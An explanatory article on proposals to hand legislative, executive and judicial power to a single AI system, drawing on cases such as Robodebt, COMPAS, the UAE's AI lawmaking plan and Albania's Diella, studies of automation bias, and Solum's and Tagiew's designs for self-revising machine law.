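# Proposals to Give One AI System Legislative, Executive and Judicial Power

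## The three powers of the state and what it means to delegate them

A government makes general rules, carries them out, and settles disputes about how they apply. These are the legislative, executive and judicial functions, and most modern constitutions give them to different bodies. Some writers have proposed, or asked readers to imagine, a state in which a single artificial intelligence (AI) system performs all three. No country has tried this, but governments have automated parts of the work, for example in traffic law.

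### The three functions

A legislature exercises legislative power when it makes a rule for everyone who uses the road, such as a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The police exercise executive power when they carry out that rule by fining a driver for doing 38. If the driver objects that the camera misread her speed, a court exercises judicial power when it decides how the rule applies to her case.

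In Britain, according to the government's guide *Speeding penalties*, a notice goes out within 14 days of a camera catching a speeding car, and the recipient has 28 days to tell the police who was driving. The driver then receives either a fixed penalty or a letter ordering a court appearance. The minimum penalty is £100 and three points on the licence. A driver given a fixed penalty can accept guilt and pay, which closes the case without a court exercising judicial power. A driver who wants to plead not guilty has to contest the charge in court, according to the Sentencing Council, which writes sentencing guidelines for England and Wales.

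A state's constitution determines which bodies do this work. In a presidential state such as the United States, voters choose the legislature and the head of the executive separately. Congress passes federal statutes, the president and the federal agencies carry them out, and the federal courts hear the disputes. In a parliamentary state such as the United Kingdom, voters elect only the legislature. The prime minister and other ministers normally sit in it and stay in office only while it supports them, so the same people lead the executive and vote on the laws. The courts are independent in both systems.

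One body may perform more than one of these functions. An executive agency, for example, may write detailed regulations and also rule on individual claims. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a survey of AI in US federal agencies, treats the adjudication of benefits and privileges as a core task of modern government, alongside enforcement. One office can hold something like all three powers over a narrow subject, but it does not have final authority, because Congress can rewrite its mandate and a court can overturn its rulings.

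Constitutions divide the functions mainly to protect people from whoever governs them. Nobody could stop an official who had the power to write a rule, enforce it against a chosen person and then judge that person's objection. If separate bodies hold the functions, and each has some means of blocking the others, abuse requires several groups of people to cooperate. Montesquieu and James Madison are the classic defenders of this arrangement, called the separation of powers. It slows government and duplicates work, drawbacks that advocates of AI government hope to remove.

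### Four scales of delegation

A public body delegates authority to software when the software's output binds people without a human decision in between. If the software only informs or recommends, and an official decides, the arrangement is decision support. The degree of delegation depends on how many functions the software performs, how wide a field it covers, how final its output is, and how easily someone can take the power back. These factors vary more or less independently.

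A speed camera that issues tickets performs part of the executive function. In *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a 2013 chapter in Beyond Transparency, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly foresaw automatic tickets for every speeding motorist, and then a speed limit that adjusts itself to traffic and weather. A system that both issued the tickets and adjusted the limit would also do some of the rule-making. If it ruled on drivers' objections as well, it would hold all three functions, though only for speeding on that road. O'Reilly stops well short of that, because he wants laws to set the goals, rights and limits, and regulators to revise the detailed rules beneath them as programmers revise code.

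Governments can have trouble telling how many of the three powers they have delegated. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, points out that legal concepts allow several interpretations, so whoever translates a statute into code has to choose among them. A government that believes it has automated only the execution of a law may also have given its programmers some influence over what the law means.

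A delegated function can cover one junction, one ministry or a whole state, and its coverage can grow while the function stays the same. Flanders had 246 average-speed installations in 2023 and 1,233 two years later, according to New Mobility News' *Annulment of traffic fine puts average speed control system under pressure* (2025). A fault in software that all the cameras share could produce wrong fines across the region, rather than on one road as a fault in a single camera would.

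Finality is how hard it is for people to set aside the software's output. At the lowest level, an official reads the output and may ignore it. A British fixed penalty is more final, because a driver who does nothing to contest it ends up paying. China's pandemic health codes were more final still. A colour change on a phone screen could restrict a person's movement, and the University of Cologne's *Rule by Algorithm When Code Displaces Law* (2026) describes how no court or police officer had made a decision that could be reviewed and appealed. At the highest level, no human body can overturn the output.

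Some writers would rule out part of this scale for certain decisions. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) sets out a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions, including those that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power or have irreversible consequences. On this view, such decisions are legitimate only if a human is present in the act of deciding and accountable for it, however capable the software. Read strictly, the principle seems to rule out automatic speeding tickets, because a fine is a mild form of coercion. Its defenders would have to give up such tickets or explain how coercive a decision must be before it requires a human.

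Revocability concerns who can take the power back, how quickly and at what cost. A Belgian case reported by New Mobility News shows that even a narrow delegation, such as speed enforcement, can be easier to end legally than financially. Johan De Mol, a mobility expert at Ghent University, was fined €53 for driving 1 km/h over the limit in the municipality of Meise. The Vilvoorde police court annulled the fine because a private company's system had established the offence automatically, which the judge held only a police officer could do. The Flemish mobility minister promised to study the ruling and amend the regulations if necessary. But Meise had signed a contract under which the company would receive almost €5.5 million between 2024 and 2031, the equivalent of 186,000 fines, and the municipality would have to make up any shortfall.

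The table places three cases on the four scales. Full delegation means delegated authority over all three functions, held by one AI system.

| | Functions | Field | Finality | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory chatbot | None | Anything from one office to a whole ministry | Its answers bind nobody | The agency can switch it off |
| Speed camera with automatic tickets | Part of the executive function | One road, or a regional network | Binding unless the driver contests the fine | Courts and ministers can intervene, though contracts may make withdrawal costly |
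| Fully delegated state | All three | The whole state | No routine human decision or appeal | Depends on what powers and practical means humans keep |

The chatbot can have a very wide reach and still hold no power. Engstrom and colleagues found chatbots at the US housing department and the immigration service, which both deal with large numbers of people. The speed camera is harder to classify because, depending on the law, the same equipment can count as delegated authority in one country and as decision support in another. National Law Review's *Assessing GDPR Guidelines Part I* (2017) notes that European data-protection regulators used speed cameras that generate tickets automatically as an example of automated decision-making in their 2017 guidelines. The Vilvoorde judge, by contrast, insisted on a police officer.

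It is uncertain whether full delegation could be revoked. The definition does not make the grant permanent, so a constitution could give an AI system all three powers and keep a clause for taking them back. But the clause would have little effect if no human institution could still enforce it.

### Algocracy and its neighbours

The common words for rule by computer do not distinguish between these scales. One of them is "algocracy", from "algorithm" and the Greek for rule. The earliest use recorded in Word Spy's *algocracy*, an online dictionary entry, is in a 1998 post to a newsgroup about a game. In it, Andrew Sayers imagined something close to full delegation, with governments made up of computers "designed expressly for the job of governing fairly", which he called algocracies for want of a better word.

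The sociologist A. Aneesh gave the word "algocracy" a different meaning in 2002 and developed it in his 2006 book *Virtual Migration*. After interviewing programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India, he distinguished three ways of controlling office workers: bureaucracy uses offices and rules, surveillance uses watching, and algocracy uses code. Extracts in P2P Foundation's *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies* give his example of a bank teller filling in a form on a screen. The teller cannot put the address where the phone number goes. Nobody has to give an order or punish a mistake, because the software allows only one way to do the job. Aneesh thought this kind of authority hardly needs people to accept it as legitimate.

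In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher brought the term "algocracy" into political theory in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He defined it as a system in which algorithms gather and organise the data behind decisions, and so structure and constrain what the people in the system can do. He set aside the scenario of computers seizing control of government. An algocracy may run automatically or under human supervision. In tax enforcement, for example, software might pick audit targets only when an official asks for them, search the records continuously and issue summonses that officials could decline to carry out, or do everything itself. All three are algocracies in his sense, though only the last removes the human decision altogether.

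"Algorithmic governance" is an even broader term. In *Algorithmic governance*, Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019) trace the French form to Rouvroy and Berns in 2009 and the first developed concept in English to Müller-Birn, Dobusch and Herbsleb in 2013. Katzenbach and Ulbricht apply the term to any rule-based coordination that relies on complex computer procedures, including content moderation on social media and the management of workers as well as the state. O'Reilly's "algorithmic regulation" also dates from 2013.

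The academic phrase "government by algorithm" can also describe modest uses of AI. *Government by Algorithm*, a later report by Engstrom and colleagues, describes tools that support government work, although its title suggests machines in charge. Of the 142 federal departments and agencies in its survey, 45% had experimented with AI or machine learning. Computer scientists on the team rated only 12% of the uses as highly sophisticated. These figures are from 2020 and are a poor guide to today's technology.

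Many of these writers have a reasonable motive for using such broad terms. They care about what algorithms do to the people subject to them, and a recommendation that officials always follow may have the same effect as an automatic order. Katzenbach and Ulbricht report the concern that police officers may be unable in practice to overrule a system that formally only advises them. But broad terms cause problems when people apply evidence about one kind of system to another. A study showing that supervised software speeds up benefit claims can look like evidence for "algorithmic government" in general, including kinds that nobody supervises.

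More careful definitions help only in part. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) includes human oversight in its definition of algorithmic government. It then distinguishes governing "through" algorithms, which are tools under direct supervision, from governing "by" algorithms, whose examples include policing platforms that allocate patrols autonomously. Katzenbach and Ulbricht sort systems by transparency and by whether a human checks the decisions, and they call the opaque, fully automated kind "out-of-control". Their scheme leaves out how many functions of the state a system holds, so an opaque network of ticketing cameras and an opaque AI legislature would fall into the same category.

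### From Cybersyn to AI agents

Attempts to steer a society by computer predate these terms. In 1962 the Soviet scientist Alexander Kharkevich proposed a national computer network to process information and control the economy. Between 1971 and 1973, Salvador Allende's government in Chile worked with the British management theorist Stafford Beer on a smaller system, Project Cybersyn, which linked state-run factories to the capital by telex. Factories sent in production figures, software checked them for signs of trouble, and managers decided what to do. During a strike of about 40,000 truck drivers in 1972, officials used parts of the system to keep goods moving. The military coup of 1973 ended the project.

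Cybersyn supported decisions over a wide field but had no authority of its own. It belongs in this history because of its method, which was to measure continuously and correct quickly. In a 2014 essay quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, the critic Evgeny Morozov saw the same cybernetic principle in O'Reilly's algorithmic regulation, although he thought the politics of the two were very far apart.

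AI has since entered all three branches, mostly as an assistant. Schneier and Sanders (2025) collect examples in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* Legislators in Brazil passed a law in 2023 that was written entirely by AI. The US appeals judge Kevin Newsom began consulting AI in 2024 for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. Private insurers use algorithms to approve and deny care for people on Medicare, the American public health programme for older people. This last example is probably the closest of the three to delegated authority. Schneier and Sanders concluded in December 2025 that people were already governed "with" AI but would not be fully governed by it any time soon.

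The technology has advanced quickly in the year since. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, which plan and carry out the steps toward a user's goal with software tools, alone or with other agents. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, they have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Developers still have only imperfect methods for monitoring these systems and for keeping them to their intended goals, which is the problem of alignment. Agents can now attempt long tasks done largely in text, such as drafting a regulation, processing benefit claims and writing a reasoned judgment. A government that wanted to try full delegation would therefore no longer have to wait for a system that could produce the necessary documents.

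## How delegated power differs from decision support

An AI system that can draft a regulation or a judgment does not yet hold any public power. It holds power once its output changes what people must do or pay, and a government can reach that point without announcing it. Three tests help to tell decision support from delegated authority:

- Does the output bind anyone without a human act?
- Can an official refuse the output at reasonable cost?
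- Who may change the rule that the software applies?

The binding test comes directly from the definition of delegated authority. It is usually easy to apply, because the law or the agency's procedure shows whether somebody has to sign. But an official who signs 500 letters in a morning may not have decided anything. The refusal test covers this case because it is based on what the official would lose by disagreeing with the software, such as an afternoon's work, a supervisor's goodwill, or her job if she turned out to be wrong.

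The binding and refusal tests measure finality, one of the four scales of delegation. Another scale is the number of functions the software performs, which depends partly on who controls the rule. When software applies a fixed formula, whoever wrote the formula keeps the lawmaking power. If the seller can change the formula, or the software can change it without anyone's approval, some of that power also passes to the seller or the software.

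### Software that advises judges

California lawyers and judges use a program called DissoMaster to calculate payments after a marriage breaks down. The legal scholar Solum (2019), in *Artificially Intelligent Law*, cites it as an early expert legal system, a program that applies formulas to the figures a user enters. Family lawyers could read about it in a software buyer's guide as early as 1989. For child support, the formula comes from section 4055 of the California Family Code:

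CS = K × [HN − (H% × TN)]

CS is the monthly payment, HN is the higher earner's net monthly income, TN is the parents' combined net monthly income, and H% is the share of time the children spend with the higher earner. K is the share of income that the law allots to the children, which depends on TN and H%. Suppose one parent nets $4,000 a month, the other $2,000, and their only child spends 20% of the time with the higher earner. K is then 0.30, and the payment is 0.30 × ($4,000 − 0.20 × $6,000), or $840 a month.

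Nobody owes the $840 until a judge orders it. The law presumes that the formula gives the right amount, so a judge who departs from it has to state her reasons, which is fairly easy to do. The legislature controls the formula, and when it changed the calculation of K starting in September 2024, software publishers had to update their programs to match.

In practice the program has more influence than its legal status suggests. Solum describes its figures as "sticky", because couples negotiating a settlement, and sometimes judges, may treat them as final. Appeals courts have objected where the law requires a judge's own judgment. California judges must weigh a list of circumstances when setting long-term spousal support, and in *In re Marriage of Schulze* (1997) an appeals court faulted a trial judge for relying instead on the computer's figure for temporary support.

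Solum also imagines a statute ordering judges to award whatever DissoMaster calculates. He considers this shorthand for enacting the formula as law. That seems right as long as the program stays the same. If its publisher could change the arithmetic in a new version, the statute would give a private firm some power to make law.

American courts already use software whose rules a private firm controls. Northpointe's COMPAS uses a questionnaire and criminal records to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The judge referred to the scores when sentencing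 him to six years in prison.

Loomis appealed, partly because he could not check the scores, whose method Northpointe treated as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report containing them to include a warning about their weaknesses, including the secrecy of the method. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

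Legally, COMPAS is decision support, because only a judge can pass sentence and she is free to ignore the score. But the company that makes it decides which answers count and how heavily, and neither the judge nor the legislature can inspect the weights. The court's restrictions are also difficult to enforce, since a judge who has read the words "high risk" may not know how much they affected her.

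### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler arithmetic than COMPAS but had far more authority. Many Australian welfare payments depend on what the recipient earned each fortnight. After a pilot in 2015, the government began in 2016 to automatically compare the earnings that recipients had reported with annual income records from the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient did not supply other evidence, the software divided the annual income by 26, used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight, and calculated a debt.

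For example, a woman might be unemployed from July to December, claim benefits honestly, and then earn A$26,000 from January to June. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she wrongly appears to have hidden that amount in each fortnight she was on benefits.

Compliance officers had previously investigated such mismatches, sometimes by asking employers for records. The new scheme largely removed that step, so recipients had to show that they did not owe the money, in some cases with payslips from years earlier. The government could therefore bill someone and start collecting the debt without any official having considered the case.

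Officials outside the welfare department could and did reject the results. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts. One member, Terry Carney, explained that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department did not appeal against his rulings but kept using the method on other people. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, the same month the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful.

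When the court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that from roughly 381,000 of them, and it agreed to refund the money, drop the remaining claims and pay a further A$112 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

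Ministers and civil servants chose Robodebt's income-averaging rule and could have withdrawn it at any time. The software had no control over it. Engin and colleagues give automated tax processing, which applies preset rules to standard data, as an example of a tool under direct human supervision. Robodebt's design looked much the same, but it gained authority because the department decided to send out its results unchecked. An agency can do that with any program, however crude.

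### The Emirates' lawmaking plan

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) approved a system for AI-assisted lawmaking and a new Regulatory Intelligence Office to design and run it. According to *Can AI Govern Us?* (Priyadarshini, 2025), the government intends to build a database of all federal and local laws, linked to court rulings and public service records. AI would use it to track the effects of laws and, in the words of the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, "regularly suggest updates to our legislation". The government presented the system to more than 120 officials in May, according to *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet, 2025).

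The Dubai Media Office announced that the system would speed up the legislative process, including research, drafting, evaluation and enactment, by up to 70%. Officials also expected costs to fall by half. Both figures are internal projections, according to The Express Tribune. The government published them before the new office had designed the system, so they are targets, and a speedup of less than 70% would still fit the "up to" wording.

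Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School whom Priyadarshini quotes, thought the UAE wanted to turn AI into a "co-legislator". The announced design does not go that far. The AI's suggestions have no legal force unless the country's human rulers enact them, and the rulers can reject any proposal, at least formally. They also control the system's goals, although whoever sets up the software will influence which laws it flags for revision.

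### Albania's AI minister

Diella, an Albanian government AI system, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the state's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet and promised that it would make all decisions on public tenders, which would make the tenders "100-percent corruption-free", Dawn reported.

Diella did not legally become a minister. It was not on the list when President Bajram Begaj approved the 16-member cabinet, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). DW and the Manila Bulletin (2025) both reported that the decree instead made Rama responsible for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister. Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the government to be a natural person, according to DW. In a video Rama played to parliament, the avatar nevertheless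 described itself as constitutional. A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella had any part in decisions, and the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot".

Politicians had used AI avatars before Diella. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* lists several, including Ion, which Romania's government introduced in 2023 as an AI adviser that would summarise what citizens wanted. The prime minister's live conversation with Ion later turned out to have been staged, and its website had stopped responding by early 2025. Kayser-Bril thinks Diella is more dangerous because it is meant to help choose who receives public money. Someone who altered its code or training data could steer contracts to favoured firms without leaving a trace.

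This makes control of the rule especially important in Albania. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged its director and deputy director over an alleged scheme to rig tenders for a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The investigation was continuing, no one had been indicted, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. But the allegations concern the agency that would maintain Diella, a minister meant to be incorruptible.

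Rama has since described a more modest role for Diella. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy and that a human institution must answer for every public decision, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). On 17 November he presented a new model of centralised procurement in a speech that appears in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella is to assemble a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates. It is also to oversee how technical specifications are drafted, spending limits calculated and bids evaluated. Rama said this work was about to begin, and the agency's summary adds that people will continue to make the decisions.

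Late in 2026, no one had shown that Diella decided any tender, though Kalemi (2026) still called it a minister in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a report for the public broadcaster. The planned file on each business matters more than the title. If an outdated tax record in that file made a firm ineligible before any official saw its bid, Diella would have made a binding decision, even if a human committee chose the winner.

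### Delegation without a vote

None of these governments asked its voters or parliament whether software should hold public power. A thought experiment Solum first published in 1992 shows how the question could go unasked. It concerns a trust, in which a person called the settlor gives a trustee money to manage for others.

At stage one, a program buys and sells shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return. The human trustee takes its advice into account but makes the final investment decisions and checks that the program follows the settlor's instructions. At stage two, the program has become a better investor than the trustee. Trusts whose trustees overrule it tend to do worse, so settlors begin to require trustees to follow its advice. Checking the program's work seems pointless, so the trustee signs what it prepares and can now take on thousands of trusts. If a beneficiary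 sues, she refers the case to her lawyers, until the program can handle lawsuits too. At stage three, a settlor wonders why he is paying her and tries to make the program the trustee.

By then, very little power is left to hand over. A trustee with 10,000 trusts and a working year of 2,000 hours has 12 minutes a year for each. She still has all her legal powers, but she has time to use them for only a handful of her clients. An observer who applied only the binding test would see a human signature on the documents and conclude that nothing had changed.

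Delegation is less troubling in Solum's example than in government because settlors give instructions about their own money, whereas citizens do not choose the terms on which a welfare office handles their claims. In government, decisions can pass to software through staffing budgets, performance targets and software contracts. For example, a finance ministry might notice that caseworkers rarely overrule the software and halve the number of caseworkers. Parliament would approve the budget without voting on who decides claims.

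The UAE's target shows how this pressure could reach legislation. Suppose that research and drafting take half the time needed to pass a law, and discussion and approval take the other half. Software that eliminated the time spent on research and drafting would save only 50%. To meet the 70% target, the government would also have to shorten discussion and approval by two-fifths. The real proportions may be different, but a minister with a speed target has a reason to approve the AI's draft that is unrelated to its quality.

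Blame adds to the pressure to follow the software. An official can point to the software if its advice turns out badly, but she alone is responsible for a bad result if she overrules it.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Laws that require human oversight rely on a reviewer to notice when the software is wrong. Studies in several fields have tested whether reviewers do, with mixed results.

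From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, and did so in 0.58% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group, attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. The clerks' formal power made almost no difference to the outcomes, though the low rate alone does not prove that they missed mistakes, because a very accurate system would need few corrections.

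In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half could consult correct advice from a chatbot, while the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was about 85% with correct advice and 73% with flawed advice. The study was small and used written cases rather than real patients, but the doctors had expertise and recent training, which many official reviewers lack.

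People also seem to carry an AI system's biases into their own decisions. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favoured one racial group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy. It reported in 2025 that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

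Other studies give more reason for confidence in reviewers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. To test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite warning signs from other evidence, they compared responses to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them warier than usual.

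De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a malfunction in a risk-scoring tool used by a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff see the score when they decide which calls to investigate, and a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although overriding the tool sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They had information besides the score, since they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records.

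Judges, too, may use risk scores less than critics of COMPAS fear. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment other than COMPAS before deciding on bail. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) found that seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that the algorithm's own recommendations were generally worse than the judge's. The judge was therefore adding something in this case, though one judge in one county cannot represent all courts.

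Differences in the reviewers' information, time and authority may explain why these results differ. The hotline staff and the judge had information about their cases that the software lacked, and they had the time and authority to act on it. The Polish clerks had authority but little time. The people choosing job candidates had little to go on beyond a short file and the recommendation. If so, human review works when the reviewer could have made the decision without the software, and it weakens as the agency cuts the staff, interviews and records that made this possible. Nearly all of these studies concern a single score or a short piece of advice, and it is probably harder to find a mistake in a 200-page draft law that is almost entirely correct.

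### Verdicts on the five systems

| | Binds without a human act? | Can an official refuse it at reasonable cost? | Who may change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DissoMaster (child support) | No, a judge makes the order | Yes, if she states her reasons | The California legislature |
| COMPAS | No, a judge passes sentence | Yes | The company that owns it |
| Robodebt | Yes | Seldom, because most cases never reached an official before the debt went out | Ministers and civil servants |
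| UAE lawmaking plan | No, under the announced design | Yes, though speed targets could raise the cost | The country's rulers, with some influence for those who build the system |
| Diella, late 2026 | No known case | There is no known decision to refuse | Lawmakers for procurement law, and AKSHI for the software |

Only Robodebt clearly held delegated authority. COMPAS and DissoMaster remain decision support, although a busy or deferential judge could rely on either so heavily that its role becomes closer to delegated power. The UAE plan and Diella are harder to classify because their governments have not shown that everything they announced is working.

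Robodebt fell far short of full delegation. It carried out one part of welfare policy, and its decisions about a person's debt were provisional and open to appeal. It could not make or revise rules, and it had no control over the tribunal members who rejected its results or the court where the government finally conceded. Even so, it took more than three years to stop. The UAE plan would cover the whole body of law but would only produce proposals. Full delegation would combine Robodebt's power to bind people with the breadth of the UAE plan, and add the power to change the rules and hear the appeals.

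## Two designs for a machine that writes, applies and revises law

Two writers have described how a system that holds all three powers might work. In the essay that discusses DissoMaster, Solum imagines a traffic authority that makes its own law. In *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like*, Tagiew (2020) surveys the technology a state would need to automate its legislature and courts. Neither design requires a superhuman AI, and people choose the system's goals in both.

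### Solum's three capacities

Solum defines "artificially intelligent law" as a deep-learning system, meaning one that improves itself by finding patterns in data, with three capacities:

1. It can generate legal norms.
2. It can apply the norms it generates.
3. It can modify those norms in response to information about their effects.

The first capacity is legislative power. The second covers executive and judicial power together, because applying a rule to a driver means catching her and then deciding her case. The third is legislative power too, but the system now uses what it has learned from enforcement. Robodebt had only part of the second capacity.

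### The Shanghai junction

Solum's example is an imaginary junction in Shanghai where ten major roads, three highways, six light-rail lines and 23 pedestrian walkways meet. Drivers get around every rule officials try, because each driver gains by cheating, even though all would be better off if nobody cheated. The jams cost 1.6 trillion yuan a year, and a simulation suggests that closing the junction would make the city's traffic far worse. The city hands the problem to the Shanghai Artificially Intelligent Traffic Authority (SAITA), which controls the signs, signals, lane markers, gates, robot vehicles and cranes.

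| Step | What SAITA does | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Sets speed limits, lane layouts and penalties | Legislative |
| Announcing it | Informs drivers through signs and broadcasts | Legislative |
| Experimenting | Varies the rules at random and compares the effects on traffic | Legislative, although the tests involve real drivers |
| Detecting violations | Watches the roads electronically | Executive |
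| Removing vehicles | Lifts offenders' cars out of traffic by crane | Executive |
| Deciding cases | Imposes fines for minor offences and jail terms for serious ones | Judicial |
| Revising the code | Adjusts penalties and creates new offences | Legislative |

SAITA's stop signs show how the experiments work. They begin as electronic copies of ordinary signs, and then the system changes them at random and learns which versions drivers respond to. The fine for running a plain stop sign eventually becomes 2,000 yuan. It is 5,000 yuan if the sign is flashing, and 10,000 if it is flashing, spinning and changing from red to orange and purple. But to find out whether a larger fine works better, the system has to charge some drivers more than others for much the same act. A human legislature that did this deliberately would have to justify it to the drivers who paid more.

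The system also invents offences. When it notices a new kind of driving that badly disrupts traffic, it coins a word for it, written with a new character, and adds a provision to the traffic code. It then explains the word to the public through billboards and entertaining videos. This publicity matters because a driver could otherwise lose her car for something she had no way of knowing was illegal. SAITA's signs are the same for everyone looking at them, but Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* describes a more extreme version, in which a system too complex for anyone to explain gives each person individual legal instructions in real time.

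In the story, bugs make traffic worse for several days, but it improves within weeks and flows smoothly within two years. Some residents then want SAITA to regulate other things. Solum invented this success, so it is not evidence that a real system would do as well, and he says he is not arguing for artificially intelligent law. He had already used the junction example in a 2014 article about a different question. According to Jotwell's review of that article, the example was meant to separate what a legal text communicates from what individual legislators had in mind. Drivers can understand SAITA's signs even though no legislator intended anything by them.

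The jail terms are the part of the story that a real city would find hardest to copy. Solum points out that automatic speeding tickets are nearly final in practice, because contesting one usually costs more than the driver could save. But many drivers facing jail would want a hearing, and the story does not mention a human court that could give them one.

### Climate, prisons and terrorism

Solum chose traffic because few people would object strongly to a machine that regulates it. He then imagines similar systems in three fields where people would. The first sets climate policy, using cost-benefit analysis to find the best way of reducing emissions, and leaves some firms and workers worse off. The second writes the rules for prisons and achieves its goals, but prisoners dislike some of the rules and the guards' unions oppose others that eliminate jobs. The third tries to prevent terrorism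 through pervasive surveillance and detains people who are planning attacks.

All three systems perform the same functions as SAITA, but their rules, unlike SAITA's, create winners and losers on politically and morally contested questions. Solum expects fierce opposition and answers objections about legitimacy mostly by comparing the systems with existing regulatory agencies.

The change of subject also affects how well the third capacity can work, a problem Solum does not discuss. SAITA gets data on a new lane layout from thousands of drivers within minutes. A prison system has to wait years for data on whether the people it released have reoffended. The terrorism system has the least to learn from, because attacks are rare and wrongful detentions would look the same in its data as correct ones, with no attack following either. It could revise its rules for years without becoming more accurate.

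### Tagiew's search for rules

SAITA learns mainly by trying its rules on the public, whereas Tagiew's design is meant to predict a rule's effects before the rule applies to anyone.

The process starts with a set of preferences, which Tagiew takes as given. The next step is mechanism design, a branch of game theory that works backwards from the behaviour somebody wants to the rules that would produce it. There are far too many possible rules for people to check, so a program searches through them. Tagiew suggests genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and combines the most promising candidates. For each candidate, the program has to predict the consequences, and Tagiew puts the methods in order:

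1. Look for published research or other reliable records of what such a rule does. If they exist, no further work is necessary.
2. If they do not, use game theory or AI to work out how people might respond, as a guide for analysing data.
3. Analyse data on how people behaved under the same rule or a similar one. If there is none, use data from earlier economic experiments.
4. If no useful data exists, run a new experiment.
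5. If the analysis still does not yield a prediction, simulate the rule with artificial people modelled on the data.

The state then writes the chosen rule as self-executing law, which is code that a computer carries out without an official applying it. Tagiew borrows the idea from smart contracts, which are agreements that a machine enforces. A vending machine is a simple example, because it hands over the goods when the buyer pays, without a court having to enforce the sale. Tagiew would include criminal law, taxes and the state's own obligations in this code. The system would also block private contracts that work against the state's preferences.

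Tagiew regards the programming language as the core of the design, because people must be able to read the rules, and the search program, simulator and enforcement system must all be able to run them. A language that allows unlimited loops can express more, but it leaves more room for bugs, and no general method can tell whether any given program written in it will finish. Many rules may not need loops. He cites a 2019 analysis of 53,757 smart contracts in which only 35.3% used loops or recursion.

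Code also cannot control what people do outside it. Tagiew gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. A program can keep each bid secret from the other bidders, but it cannot stop them from phoning one another.

The simulation step has become easier since 2020, because language models can play the artificial people, but its results are still hard to trust. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models the profiles of 10,000 imaginary people and asked whether each would commit a crime in a tempting situation. For one developed country, where the real assault rate was 0.26%, one model produced a rate of 0.25% and another 12%. In a separate test, none of the imaginary people committed theft, assault or a prostitution offence once they believed that serious consequences were likely. A legislature that relied on this simulation would conclude that a severe enough penalty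 could eliminate shoplifting. Stronger models were available even then, and newer ones may do better, but a government would still need real crime figures to know which simulation to believe.

### The eviction game

Tagiew applies his approach to German rental law. A landlord can take legal action once a tenant owes two months' rent, but according to Tagiew, more than a year may pass before the authorities carry out an eviction. Meanwhile, the landlord pays the costs and risks vandalism. A bankrupt tenant wants to delay the eviction as long as possible because homelessness can do permanent damage.

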